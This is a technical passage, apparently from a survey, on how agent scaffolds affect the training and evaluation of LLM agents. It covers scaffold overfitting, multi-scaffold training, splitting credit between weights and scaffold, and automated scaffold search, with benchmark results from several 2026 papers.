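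*Format overfitting* ties the model to one way of writing actions. If the scaffold switches from tagged text to structured function calls, the model makes more calls that the parser can't read. The invalid calls measured in ALFWorld are a similar problem.

*Context-structure overfitting* is a model's dependence on how the training scaffold arranges the history. A model trained with the latest test result always at the end of its context may overlook that result if another scaffold moves it into a summary.

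*Control-flow overfitting* concerns decisions that the scaffold handles for the model. If the training scaffold always prompts the model to reflect after a failed test and controls when it stops, the model gets little practice at reflecting unprompted or deciding when to stop.

The report gives no measurements for the three kinds, so it doesn't show how common each one is. The team's remedy is to vary the scaffold during training. It compares this to domain randomization, which varies a training environment's incidental features so that a model can't rely on them. The scaffold variations include different call formats, full or summarized histories, and control flow ranging from a bare loop to explicit planning. The team trained in mini-swe-agent, a simple coding scaffold, and in complex ones such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw.

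Scaffolds can vary this much without new graders because the grade for a coding task depends on whether the final code passes its tests. The team also rewrote tool names and output formats in its training examples and added faults such as missing dependencies and cut-off output. But it ran its main evaluation in Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so those scores don't measure how well the model handles a scaffold it wasn't trained in.

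### Training for the average scaffold

Training in many scaffolds changes the objective. If q(h) is the share of attempts that run in scaffold h, training now tries to raise

J̄(θ) = Σₕ q(h) · J(θ, h)

and the gradient is the same average of the separate gradients:

∇J̄(θ) = Σₕ q(h) · ∇J(θ, h)

The two policies from the earlier example score differently under this objective. If half the attempts use a scaffold that names the tool Go and half use one that names it NavigateTo, the policy that always writes "Go" fails in half of them. The policy that reads the list works with both scaffolds, so training now favours reading.

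Averaging gradients across scaffolds can also teach the model a behaviour that suits only some of them. In the one-weight model, suppose half the attempts use the good retriever and half the poor one. The two gradients were +0.10 and −0.05, so their average is +0.025 and the model learns to search every time. Its average score rises to 50%, but it scores only 20% with the poor retriever, where never searching would score 40%. A model that could recognize the retriever from its context would search only with the good one and average 60%. Training across scaffolds therefore works best when the model can tell from its context which behaviour suits the current scaffold.

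The choice of q also matters, because a scaffold used in 1% of attempts has little influence on the average and an unseen scaffold has none. Good performance in an unseen scaffold depends on whether what the model learned in other scaffolds carries over.

### Eighteen scaffolds out of 243

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach systematically. They divided a scaffold into five components and had another language model write two alternatives to the original version of each:

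| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | Same rules inside a product description | Same rules inside a story and role |
| Tool interface | Ordinary names | Related names, plus useless decoy tools | Meaningless names, plus decoys |
| Tool output | Plain | Added server details | Added structured details |
| History | Kept in full | Summary plus the last five turns | Summary in a file plus the last three turns |
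| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first, then check progress every three steps |

Three versions of each of five components give 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. The researchers trained in 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears six times and each pair of versions from different components appears twice. Eighteen is the smallest number that allows this balance. The model attempted each task in two similar scaffolds, one after the other.

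The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, and the tasks involved office work, analysis and programming. For the test, the researchers used 18 other combinations from the 243. They also tested in Claude Code, which shares none of the constructed components. The larger model, trained with GRPO, got these scores on ClawGym-Bench:

| Training | Original scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
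|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold only | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

The model trained in one scaffold lost almost 12 points on the unseen combinations, while the model trained in 18 lost about one. In the original scaffold, the model trained in 18 scored only 0.19 points lower than the model trained in that scaffold alone. Across three benchmarks, two model sizes and two algorithms, training in 18 scaffolds beat training in the original one in every comparison, on the unseen combinations and in Claude Code.

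The unseen combinations are a fairly easy test, because training had included every component separately. The gains were smaller in Claude Code, which is a harder test. For the 4B model with GRPO, the ClawGym-Bench score rose from 18.08 before training to 52.78 after it on the unseen combinations, but only from 33.90 to 45.37 in Claude Code. Much of the larger gain may come from learning to handle the constructed variants, including tools with meaningless names.

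The main comparison also overstates the method's benefit, because the original scaffold was a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model separately in three other single scaffolds, and all three gave better results. Averaged over the three benchmarks, training in the 18 scaffolds beat training in the original one by 9.8 points on unseen combinations and 8.7 in Claude Code. It beat training in the best single scaffold by 5.1 and 1.1 points. Training in that one awkward scaffold, which had renamed tools, decoys, cluttered output and short histories, therefore brought most of the benefit in Claude Code.

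Training on all 243 scaffolds with the same number of updates gave worse results than training on the chosen balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the test scaffolds. A random set of 18 also did worse, scoring 47.90 on ClawGym-Bench compared with 52.78 for the balanced set. For the 4B model, training on three scaffolds produced about three quarters of the gain on that benchmark's unseen combinations.

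The way the researchers paired scaffolds for each task may be one reason for the poor result with all 243, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. For the second scaffold, the program picked the one in the training set most similar to the first. In the full set, the two differ in only one component, while in the balanced set of 18 they differ in two, usually the tool interface and the workflow. With the balanced set, the model therefore trained on the same task in two more clearly different forms.

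### Using other scaffolds only after failure

Averaging can lower the score by more than 0.19 points. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that works well in one scaffold, and used other scaffolds only to help train it. They first had a language model edit the original scaffold to repair observed failures, which produced 19 variants. When few steps remain, one variant reminds the model to save one for submitting its answer.

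During training, the model then makes eight attempts at each task in the original scaffold. If at least one succeeds, the algorithm uses that group as usual. If all eight fail, several language models vote on which variants suit the task. The model being trained makes one new attempt in each of the top eight variants, and these attempts replace the failed group. Dropping the failed attempts loses nothing, because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose attempts all have the same outcome.

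This differs from an average with fixed shares, because the use of each variant depends on the task and on what the current weights can already do. The update raises the probability of successful actions in the variant's context, with its reminder in view. Nothing in the gradient formula guarantees that the model will act the same way without the reminder, so the researchers tested the trained model in the original scaffold. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps:

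| Training | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.62% | 31.93% |
| GRPO | 60.31% | 48.98% |
| GRPO, with new attempts in the original scaffold after failure | 61.83% | 51.91% |
| GRPO, fixed mixture with Claude Code | 57.63% | 46.69% |
| GRPO, fixed mixture with four variants | 58.78% | 47.84% |
| *Harness-S* | 67.56% | 56.87% |

Both fixed mixtures scored below plain GRPO. They improved average performance across several scaffolds but reduced it on the one used in the test, though on software tasks they scored slightly above plain GRPO. The fixed mixtures also put attempts from different scaffolds in one group, which adds the noise that Song and colleagues avoided by using separate groups. *Harness-S* has the same problem in its replacement groups, but uses them only when the original scaffold has produced no successes.

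The choice of variants mattered. Retrying in random variants of the scaffold after a failure gave an average success rate of 50.76%, slightly below retrying in the original scaffold.

Before training, using the best-ranked scaffold for each task instead of the original one raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about 14 points. After training, it raised that share by only 0.8 points, so the model had apparently learned to do without most of the extra help. The chosen scaffolds still made the trained model more reliable, raising its average success per attempt by 4.6 points, compared with 13.5 before training.

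The *Harness-S* model also remained somewhat sensitive to the scaffold outside this family. On AppWorld and on software tasks, it did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than the models trained in other ways, but worse than in its original scaffold. The variants all stayed fixed during training; changing them while the weights train raises further problems.

### Missing skill or missing expression

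When a trained model does badly in a new scaffold, its weights may lack a skill the task needs, or the model may have the skill but be unable to use it through the new interface.

It may seem odd that a model could lack the skill after scoring well in training. But the training scaffold may have supplied the skill itself, for instance by keeping track of what the agent was carrying or by deciding when to stop. A high score in the original scaffold therefore fits both explanations, and other measurements have to separate them:

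| Measurement in the new scaffold | If the weights lack the skill | If they can't express it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls with an invalid format | Can be low | High |
| Score after adding code that translates the model's calls | Stays low | Recovers |
| Score after restoring the old scaffold's help, but not its call format | Recovers if the help had supplied the skill | Stays low |
| Score after brief further training, compared with the untrained model given the same training | Little better | Much better |

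The ALFWorld study reports the first of these measurements. After GiGPO in the minimal scaffold, 81.2% of the 7B model's calls to the regrouped tools had an invalid format. In one example, the model wrote GoTo("countertop 1"), which names the correct destination but a tool that doesn't exist. The model seems to have chosen the right action but written the call incorrectly.

The model trained in the rich scaffold used the new format correctly in 95.7% of its calls, but the simulator rejected 34.9% of those calls because the action was impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a closed drawer. Its remaining errors therefore had more to do with choosing the right action than with the format. Determining whether it had lost any skill would also require its share of impossible actions with the original tools.

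Missing skill is easier to see when the tasks change and the interface stays fixed. Kim, Choi and colleagues trained the 7B model with GiGPO only on tasks that involve placing two objects. In the minimal scaffold, it solved none of the tasks that involve cooling something, although the tool names and call format were the same as in training. In the rich scaffold, it solved 51.4% of them, perhaps because it could read there that cooling requires a fridge and that it must already be holding the object.

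Bai and colleagues looked for the difference in complete records of attempts, which they had GPT-5.4 grade on six abilities. Training in many scaffolds most improved the model's ability to keep track of progress, follow the required workflow and recover from errors. It improved handling of the interface less. This suggests that the model gained more than familiarity with different formats. However, the grader could see how each attempt went, and may have given successful attempts higher marks for every ability.

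*Harness-S* gives an example that suggests a skill transferred between scaffolds. During training, the model reset a payment app password with help from a variant scaffold. After training, it reset a shopping account password in the original scaffold, while the model trained with plain GRPO read the reset code but never changed the password. A single case could be luck, but the format of the calls can't explain the difference, because both models worked in the same scaffold.

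None of these studies ran the translation test, which would be the most direct check for expression. The test is difficult because the translator must not make any of the model's choices. Turning GoTo("countertop 1") into the new format is safe because the model's output already names the destination. In another ALFWorld example, the model wrote goto_dresser() where the correct target was "dresser 1". If the room had two dressers, a translator that filled in the number would be choosing between them for the model.

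## Measuring the model's and the scaffold's shares of a result

Measuring outcome credit requires running more than one agent. The basic experiment runs all four combinations of two sets of weights and two scaffolds on the same tasks with the same grader, then compares the average scores. If an old agent and a new one differ in both weights and scaffold, testing only those two gives two of the four scores, which isn't enough to tell which part made the difference.

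*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* includes such an experiment. The paper presents HarnessAdapt-RL, a method that trains a coding model and revises its scaffold during the same run.

### A model trained while its scaffold changed

The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the starting scaffold, H₀, was mini-swe-agent, which offers the model only a command line. Training went through 1,058 software-repair tasks twice, using GRPO and a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests. Two other language models provided help of different kinds:

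- *Skills* are short texts about a single task. A frozen teacher model compares two of the trained model's attempts, preferably a success and a failure. In about 100 words, it explains when and why a repair strategy applies, without naming files or functions. The model sees skills only during training.
- *Tools and hooks* are code that serves every task. A hook inserts a message at a particular moment, such as a reminder to submit when few turns remain. GPT-5.6 Sol looks for problems that recur across attempts and writes changes to fix them. The finished tools and hooks stay with the model after training.

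To test each proposed change, the researchers ran 184 attempts with it and 184 without it, using the same weights. They kept the change if it raised either the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training, and lowered neither. An attempt is usable if it finishes within the limits and its group contains both successes and failures. Six of the nine proposals met this rule, which does not check for statistical significance. One of the six raised the pass rate by 3.5% of its previous value, or at most six more successes in 184 attempts.

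Early changes added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Later, the model ran fewer tests of its own code. In a run that kept the first-pass scaffold, the average fell from 2.83 tests per attempt at the start of the first pass to 1.21 at the start of the second. GPT-5.6 Sol responded by making the tool that prepares a submission run related tests automatically. The finished scaffold, H₂, has eight tools and five hooks in addition to the command line.

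The researchers tested the agents on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents solved in one attempt with all skills removed, averaged over three evaluations.

| Training | Scaffold at test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | H₀ | 42.2 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | H₀ | 47.8 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| GRPO in OpenHands, a scaffold designed by people | OpenHands | 51.4 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
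| GRPO with skills | H₀ | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| GRPO with skills, after a scaffold search with the untrained model | Result of that search | 55.2 | 33.0 | 37.0 |
| HarnessAdapt-RL | H₂ | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| New model, GRPO with skills in the finished H₂ | H₂ | 56.8 | 38.3 | 38.9 |

In H₀, the model trained with skills beat the model trained without them by 4.4, 3.3 and 1.3 points, even though neither had skills at test time and plain GRPO used twice as many attempts for its updates. The weights had therefore retained some benefit from the skills. But the paper reports no test scores with the skills still in place, so it doesn't show whether removing them lowered the model's scores.

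The content of the skills mattered. Hints that named the exact code change raised training success further, but the resulting model scored below the one trained with plain GRPO on all three tests. Its training attempts were 41% shorter than GRPO's, probably because the hints let it skip finding the faulty code.

When the researchers removed the tools and hooks by putting the HarnessAdapt-RL weights back into H₀, the scores fell by 4.8, 7.7 and 4.7 points. On Verified, the model with those weights still solved 52.8% of tasks, five points more than plain GRPO in the same scaffold.

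The new model in the last row started from the original weights and trained in H₂ from the first step. It came within one point of HarnessAdapt-RL on every test, so the weights apparently didn't need to develop alongside the scaffold once H₂ was available. But a search that used the untrained model's attempts had produced a weaker scaffold. Some outcome credit for the design of H₂ may therefore belong to the trained weights, since their attempts revealed what to fix. Comparing the finished weights and scaffolds can't measure this contribution.

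All these results come from one training run per configuration. The three evaluations repeat only the test, so they don't show how much the scores would change if the training or the scaffold search were repeated.

### Splitting a gain of 5.4 points

For the basic experiment, the researchers took two sets of weights, both trained with skills, and tested each in both scaffolds. The scores on Verified were:

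| Weights | In H₀ | In H₂ | Gain from H₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in H₀ | 52.2 | 54.2 | 2.0 |
| Trained while the scaffold changed | 52.8 | 57.6 | 4.8 |
| Gain from the new weights | 0.6 | 3.4 | |

Changing both parts raises the score from 52.2 to 57.6, a gain of 5.4 points. The new weights alone bring 0.6 points, and the new scaffold alone brings 2.0. The remaining 2.8 points are the interaction effect, the part of the gain that appears only when the two are combined:

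J(θ′, h′) − J(θ′, h) − J(θ, h′) + J(θ, h) = 57.6 − 52.8 − 54.2 + 52.2 = 2.8

Here θ′ and h′ are the new weights and the new scaffold.

If a developer changes the weights first, the weights appear to contribute 0.6 points and the scaffold 4.8. If the developer changes the scaffold first, the scaffold appears to contribute 2.0 points and the weights 3.4. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders. It assigns (0.6 + 3.4)/2 = 2.0 points to the weights and (2.0 + 4.8)/2 = 3.4 to the scaffold.

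With two parts, the Shapley value gives each part half of the interaction. It is the only rule that meets a certain set of fairness conditions, including that parts with interchangeable contributions get equal shares. But those conditions are a choice, and the four scores are equally compatible with other ways of dividing a joint gain. Suppose a new tool-call format works only with weights trained to use it, and the two together add 10 points. Either part alone adds nothing and removing either loses all 10, so a split of five and five is only a convention.

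When the interaction is small, the choice of rule for dividing credit hardly matters. In the invented search agent from the first section, better reading alone raised J from 0.52 to 0.58, a better retriever alone raised it to 0.73, and both together would raise it to 0.82. The interaction is only 0.03 of the total gain of 0.30, so the credit for better reading is between 0.06 and 0.09 whatever the order. In the HarnessAdapt-RL experiment, by contrast, the interaction is 52% of the gain, and the credit for the weights varies from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

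The individual differences are more useful than the Shapley values for practical decisions. A developer can expect to gain 2.0 points by installing H₂ around the old weights, or to lose 4.8 points by removing it from the new weights. The scaffold's Shapley value, 3.4 points, is not the expected effect of either change.

This split also covers only the difference between two trained models. The untrained model scored 42.2 in H₀, so the whole gain is 15.4 points, and training with skills in H₀ accounts for 10 of them if we count it first. Splitting the 15.4 points between training and scaffold would require the untrained model's score in H₂, which the paper doesn't report.

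The interaction is uncertain, with a 95% interval on Verified from −0.1 to 5.6 points. On all three tests combined, the estimate is 2.5 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.2. This is decent evidence that these particular weights benefit more from H₂ than the others do, but the intervals cover only variation between tasks. A different training run could easily change a 0.6-point contribution from the weights to zero or 2 points.

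### Shares of variance

With more than two models and scaffolds, researchers can measure how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds. Each pairing attempted 107 medical tasks three times, making 8,025 attempts in total. The tasks covered clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, work with clinical data, and hospital administration in a web browser.

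For each kind of task, they wrote the average score of model m in scaffold h on run s as

y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

μ is the overall mean. α is a model's average minus μ, and β is a scaffold's average minus μ. γ is the average of a model-scaffold pair minus the sum of μ, α and β, so it measures the interaction. ε is one run's result minus its pair's average. Squaring α, β, γ and ε and adding up each one's squares over all runs gives four sums. Because every model ran in every scaffold equally often, these sums add up exactly to the total squared variation around μ.

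The four Verified scores show how a share of variance differs from a share of a gain. Their mean is 54.2. On average, the two sets of weights score 1.0 above and below the mean, and the two scaffolds score 1.7 above and below it. The interaction adds or subtracts 0.7 in every cell. Squaring these gives 1.00, 2.89 and 0.49, so the weights account for 23% of the variance, the scaffold for 66% and the interaction for 11%. But the interaction was 52% of the gain, because the gain is measured from one starting agent, while variance is based on squared deviations from the mean of all four scores.

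On average across the four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and run-to-run variation for 18%. These shares differed greatly between tasks. On questions about patient histories, the scaffold accounted for 25%, or 40% including the interaction. On clinical data work, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

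Wang and colleagues summarize the scaffold and the interaction together as "about a quarter" of the variance, but some of that is noise. Averages over three runs still vary by chance, and this variation looks like interaction. If it is independent and equally large for all pairs, it is expected to add 16/50 of the run-to-run sum of squares to the interaction in a design of this size, which would be about 6 of the interaction's 12 percentage points.

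The shares also depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes. For patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model across all five models, but 1.45 times as much across only the three models in the paper's main table. Adding one very weak model can make scaffolds look unimportant, even if every scaffold works as before.

In the two kinds of task that require a written answer, the scaffold mostly affected whether the agent delivered one. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, scores on questions the model answered in every scaffold differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while answer rates differed by up to 0.54. For example, the ZeroClaw scaffold with Qwen3.6-35B reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

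Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold with parts they could switch off one at a time. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks from 0.18 to zero but didn't change Qwen3.6-35B's average score. The contribution of a single component, like that of a whole scaffold, can therefore depend on the model.

### Large and small scaffold effects

One of the largest published scaffold effects concerns GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In the Standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories.

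| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores in the two scaffolds are 62.7% and 99.9%. At equal effort, the scores differ by 36 to 81 points. The page lists one score per setting, and the dip at low effort suggests that the Standard scores may be noisy, but noise could hardly explain such a large difference at every effort level.

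Reasoning effort and scaffold interact here too, but in the opposite direction from HarnessAdapt-RL. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard scaffold and 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. Making both changes adds 63.4 points, less than the sum of the separate gains (27.5 from effort and 61.5 from the scaffold), so the interaction is −25.6 points. Either change can produce many of the same successes, and no score can rise above 100%. The credit for reasoning effort is 27.5 points if effort is changed first and 1.9 if the scaffold is changed first.

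Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so the comparison changed both the model and the scaffold. If the model is changed first, using Astra's best Standard score as the intermediate step, the model accounts for 54.9 points of the difference and the scaffold for 37.2. Changing the scaffold first requires Sol's score in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold improvement for Sol from retaining reasoning and compacting the history. If the same factor applied to the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%, and the scaffold would account for only about 16 points.

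*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports much smaller scaffold differences for coding agents. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. Changing the scaffold therefore changed a model's score by at most 8 percentage points.

But 50 tasks are too few to show that the true effects are small. The 95% interval is 0 to 18 points for the largest difference and −8 to 12 points for the two-point difference. Vats and Golev also gave the scaffolds nearly identical prompt templates, which removed one source of variation. The number of tokens used per solved task differed far more, by a factor of about 40 between the highest and lowest scaffolds, although part of that ratio may come from how each scaffold counts tokens.

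If each combination of model and scaffold runs only once, a difference between scaffolds could be the difference between two runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore tested seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same agent.

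Some scaffold differences in their study exceeded that noise, but the direction depended on the model, so an average over models would hide them. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two on 445 easier tasks, apparently because it didn't continue responses that hit a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks.

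The large and small results are compatible, because a scaffold's measured effect depends on what the alternative lacks. The coding scaffolds all let a model run commands and see the results, which may be enough for a capable model. The Standard scaffold for the games, however, discards reasoning that Astra evidently needs. Any estimate of how much a scaffold matters therefore has to specify the model, the task set and the replacement scaffold.

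### Subtracting what would have happened otherwise

All the comparisons so far took place after training. A training algorithm can also build a comparison into the reward, by subtracting the score that the system would have reached without the learner. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea, the difference reward, for groups of learning agents that share one overall score G:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with cᵢ in place of zᵢ)

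Here z is everything the group did, zᵢ is learner i's part of it, and cᵢ is a fixed default, such as doing nothing. The subtracted score does not depend on what learner i did, so anything learner i does to raise Dᵢ raises G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation that the other learners cause.

The method assumes we can compute the score for a situation that never happened. In Wolpert and Tumer's formula, the other agents' actions stay fixed. That is hard to apply to a search agent, because a model that receives no passages will usually write a different answer. The replacement run therefore has to let later steps respond to the change, and the result depends on how they respond.

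Difference rewards can guide learning even though they don't divide a result into shares. In the Verified experiment, replacing the new weights with the old ones in H₂ lowers the score by 3.4 points, and replacing H₂ with H₀ while keeping the new weights lowers it by 4.8. These differences add up to 8.2, more than the whole gain of 5.4, because each includes the full interaction of 2.8.

The *s3* searcher described earlier learns from such a reward, which subtracts the frozen answering model's accuracy with plain retrieval, a simple lookup of the original question. The subtraction alone doesn't change the average update, but the choice of training questions does. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train only on questions that the answering model gets wrong with plain retrieval, so the subtracted term is always 0 and the reward is ordinary accuracy. This filter concentrates training on questions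 where better searching can help, but the reward never penalizes the searcher for spoiling an answer that plain retrieval would have got right. The filter also relies on one earlier answer per question, so if the answering model's output varies, the searcher gets credit for some successes that would have happened with plain retrieval too.

The searcher's apparent value depends heavily on the baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, average accuracy over six question sets was 31.3% without documents and 48.5% with plain retrieval. It was 54.0% with documents from the *Search-R1* model and 56.1% with documents from the *s3* searcher. The *s3* searcher therefore adds 24.8 points over no documents, 7.6 over plain retrieval and 2.1 over *Search-R1*.

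The searcher's gain over plain retrieval, however, hardly depends on the answering model. It is 7.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B, 7.0 with Qwen2.5-14B and 7.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. Because the gain varies by less than one point across these models, it can be credited to the searcher with little ambiguity.

Running an agent without one part of its scaffold may be a poor baseline for measuring that part's effect. An agent with a written plan, for example, has more specific information than an agent without one, but it also has a longer prompt. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, separated these two differences in simulated customer-service tasks by replacing the plan with the same number of shuffled words from the company's policy. The real plans raised success by 7.17 points over the shuffled text (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). This comparison would exaggerate the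 plans' benefit if the shuffled text hurt performance, but there is no sign that it did, since agents given that text did 1.89 points better than agents with no added text.

GRPO's group average, by contrast, gives no information about replacing either part, because all attempts in a group share the same weights and scaffold.

### Skill and luck

A single attempt can also go well or badly because a tool happened to return a good or bad result. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate such chance events from the effects of an agent's actions. In their example, two people buy lottery tickets and one wins. Picking the winning numbers led to the prize, but in a fair lottery every choice has the same expected value, so the difference between the two people is luck.

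To make this precise, they treat the environment as a second player, "nature", that chooses what happens after each action. For an attempt with one reward at the end and no discounting of later rewards, their equation becomes

R = V(start) + Σₜ Aₜ + Σₜ Bₜ

V(start) is the average reward from the starting point. Aₜ, which they call skill, is how much the agent's action at step t changed the expected reward. Bₜ, which they call luck, is how much nature's response then changed it, compared with the average over all responses that could have followed that action.

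In the earlier example of a sound query that returned poor passages, the expected reward was 0.7 before the query and 0.2 after the passages arrived, and the attempt failed. The simple form of PPO gave the query −0.7 and the answer −0.2. The equation separates the query's effect from the retriever's. If the query was about as good as the model's usual choice, its skill term is 0, so it is not penalized for the poor passages. The retriever's luck term is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, and the answer's skill term is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Added to the starting value of 0.7, these terms give the final reward of 0.

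Calculating the luck term requires an average over responses that didn't occur. Pan and Schölkopf trained a separate network to model the possible responses and tested the method on small video games. Modelling everything that a search engine or a command line might return is much harder. If a tool call uses few resources, a training program could instead repeat it several times and average the estimated values.

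"Skill" in this equation includes the model's lucky guesses. If the model guesses "Ronald Ryan" at random and is right, the success counts as skill because the model chose the words. The equation separates the model's choices from events outside the model, whether or not the model had a good reason for its choices.

The luck term also doesn't measure the scaffold's share. If a retriever always returns the same passages for the same query, only one response is possible, so the luck term is always zero. With such a retriever, the expected reward in the example above would already be 0.2 once the model had written the query. The query would then get a skill term of −0.5, and the retriever's poor quality would look like a bad choice by the model.

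The one-weight model from the derivation shows the same problem over many attempts. With the good retriever, the average reward at the start is 0.6 and the skill term for searching is +0.2. With the poor retriever, the average is 0.3 and the skill term is −0.1. If each retriever always returns the same passages for the same query, the difference between them appears only in the starting average and the value of the model's actions, not in any luck term. Measuring it therefore still requires running the same weights with both retrievers.

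## What happens when the scaffold is optimized as well

When the scaffold h is fixed, training can raise J(θ, h) only by changing the weights θ. Improving h requires another method, because h is a program and J has no gradient with respect to it. A turn limit can be 2 or 3 but nothing in between, and a parser either accepts a call or rejects it, so these parts of h can't be adjusted in arbitrarily small steps.

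In scaffold search, a person or a language model proposes a change to the scaffold's code, runs the agent with it, and keeps the change if the score rises.

### Search by trial and error

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave this job to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. The weights of the task model stay frozen, and each round goes like this:

1. The coding agent looks through a folder that holds the code, the scores and the full records of attempts for every scaffold tried so far.
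2. It writes one or more new scaffolds.
3. A program checks that each new scaffold runs, then tests it with the frozen model on a fixed set of tasks, the search set.
4. The code, score and records go into the folder, and the next round begins.

A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues say that their system "assigns credit at the harness level". Comparing two scaffolds with the same weights measures J(θ, h′) − J(θ, h), the outcome credit for a whole edit. The coding agent can't tell from the score alone which line of code caused the difference, so it has to read the records. In a text classification experiment, the best scaffold reached 56.7% accuracy when the agent could read the records, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and summaries.

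The records also helped the agent separate the effects of changes it had made together. In one run on command-line tasks, two early candidates combined fixes to the program with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than before. The agent guessed that the prompt had caused the drop and tested the fixes without it. Later it added a feature without changing the existing logic, and that version was the best of the run.

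A scaffold search can also overfit to the tasks used to evaluate it. On TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks. Their scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the hand-written scaffold it started from, a lead of one or two tasks. They checked the code for task-specific text, but that check can't detect subtler overfitting. In their mathematics experiment, which used separate test problems, a retrieval scaffold that they selected with one small model also improved the scores of four other models by 1.6 to 8.7 points over no retrieval. The average gain was 4.7 points, but ordinary keyword retrieval alone gained 3.4.

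### A second model that writes the scaffold

In these searches, the model that proposes edits never learns from the results, because its own weights stay fixed. Developers can train it too. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, call the model that writes the scaffold the Engineer and the model that does the task the Solver. The Engineer reads feedback from earlier attempts, e, and writes a program h. The Solver then works on the task x inside h. The probability of the whole sequence is

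P(h, τ | x, e) = π_E(h | e; θ_E) × P(τ | x; θ_S, h)

The Engineer's weights θ_E appear only in the first factor and the Solver's weights θ_S only in the second, so the logarithm of P has two separate gradients, one over the program's tokens and one over the Solver's tokens. The same reward scales both. As with a search engine, no derivative passes through the program.

Text in the scaffold can receive gradient credit when a model in training writes it. But the Engineer and the Solver share a reward, which doesn't divide outcome credit between them. If the Engineer writes a sound program and the Solver misreads a label, the reward penalizes both. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses one model for both roles, so a single set of weights receives both gradients.

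Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained only the scaffold writer, a model with nine billion weights. It reads a batch of failed attempts by a frozen task model and writes a patch, which can change what the task model reads, correct or block its actions, and step in when it gets stuck. The task model then repeats every task in the batch, including those it had solved. The reward is the average change in score:

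r = (1/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ with the patch − Rᵢ without it)

A valid patch's reward is the task model's score with the patch minus its score without it. If the model solves four of ten tasks without a patch, a patch that raises this to six gets +0.2, and one that lowers it to three gets −0.1. An invalid patch gets 0. The writer makes eight patches for the same batch, and GRPO compares them. The old score is the same for all eight, so subtracting it only affects how an invalid patch ranks, placing it below a useful patch and above a harmful one.

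Shao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, WebShop and DBBench, a set of database tasks. The task model's average success rose from 44.3% to 53.6%. With a writer that had only imitated examples from GPT-5.5, the average was 46.4%, so most of the gain came from the reward. They then fine-tuned the task model, and training a new writer for it raised the average from 59.2% to 64.2%. Most of that gain came from ALFWorld, which rose from 71.2% to 84.0%, while WebShop rose from 42.6% to 43.0%.

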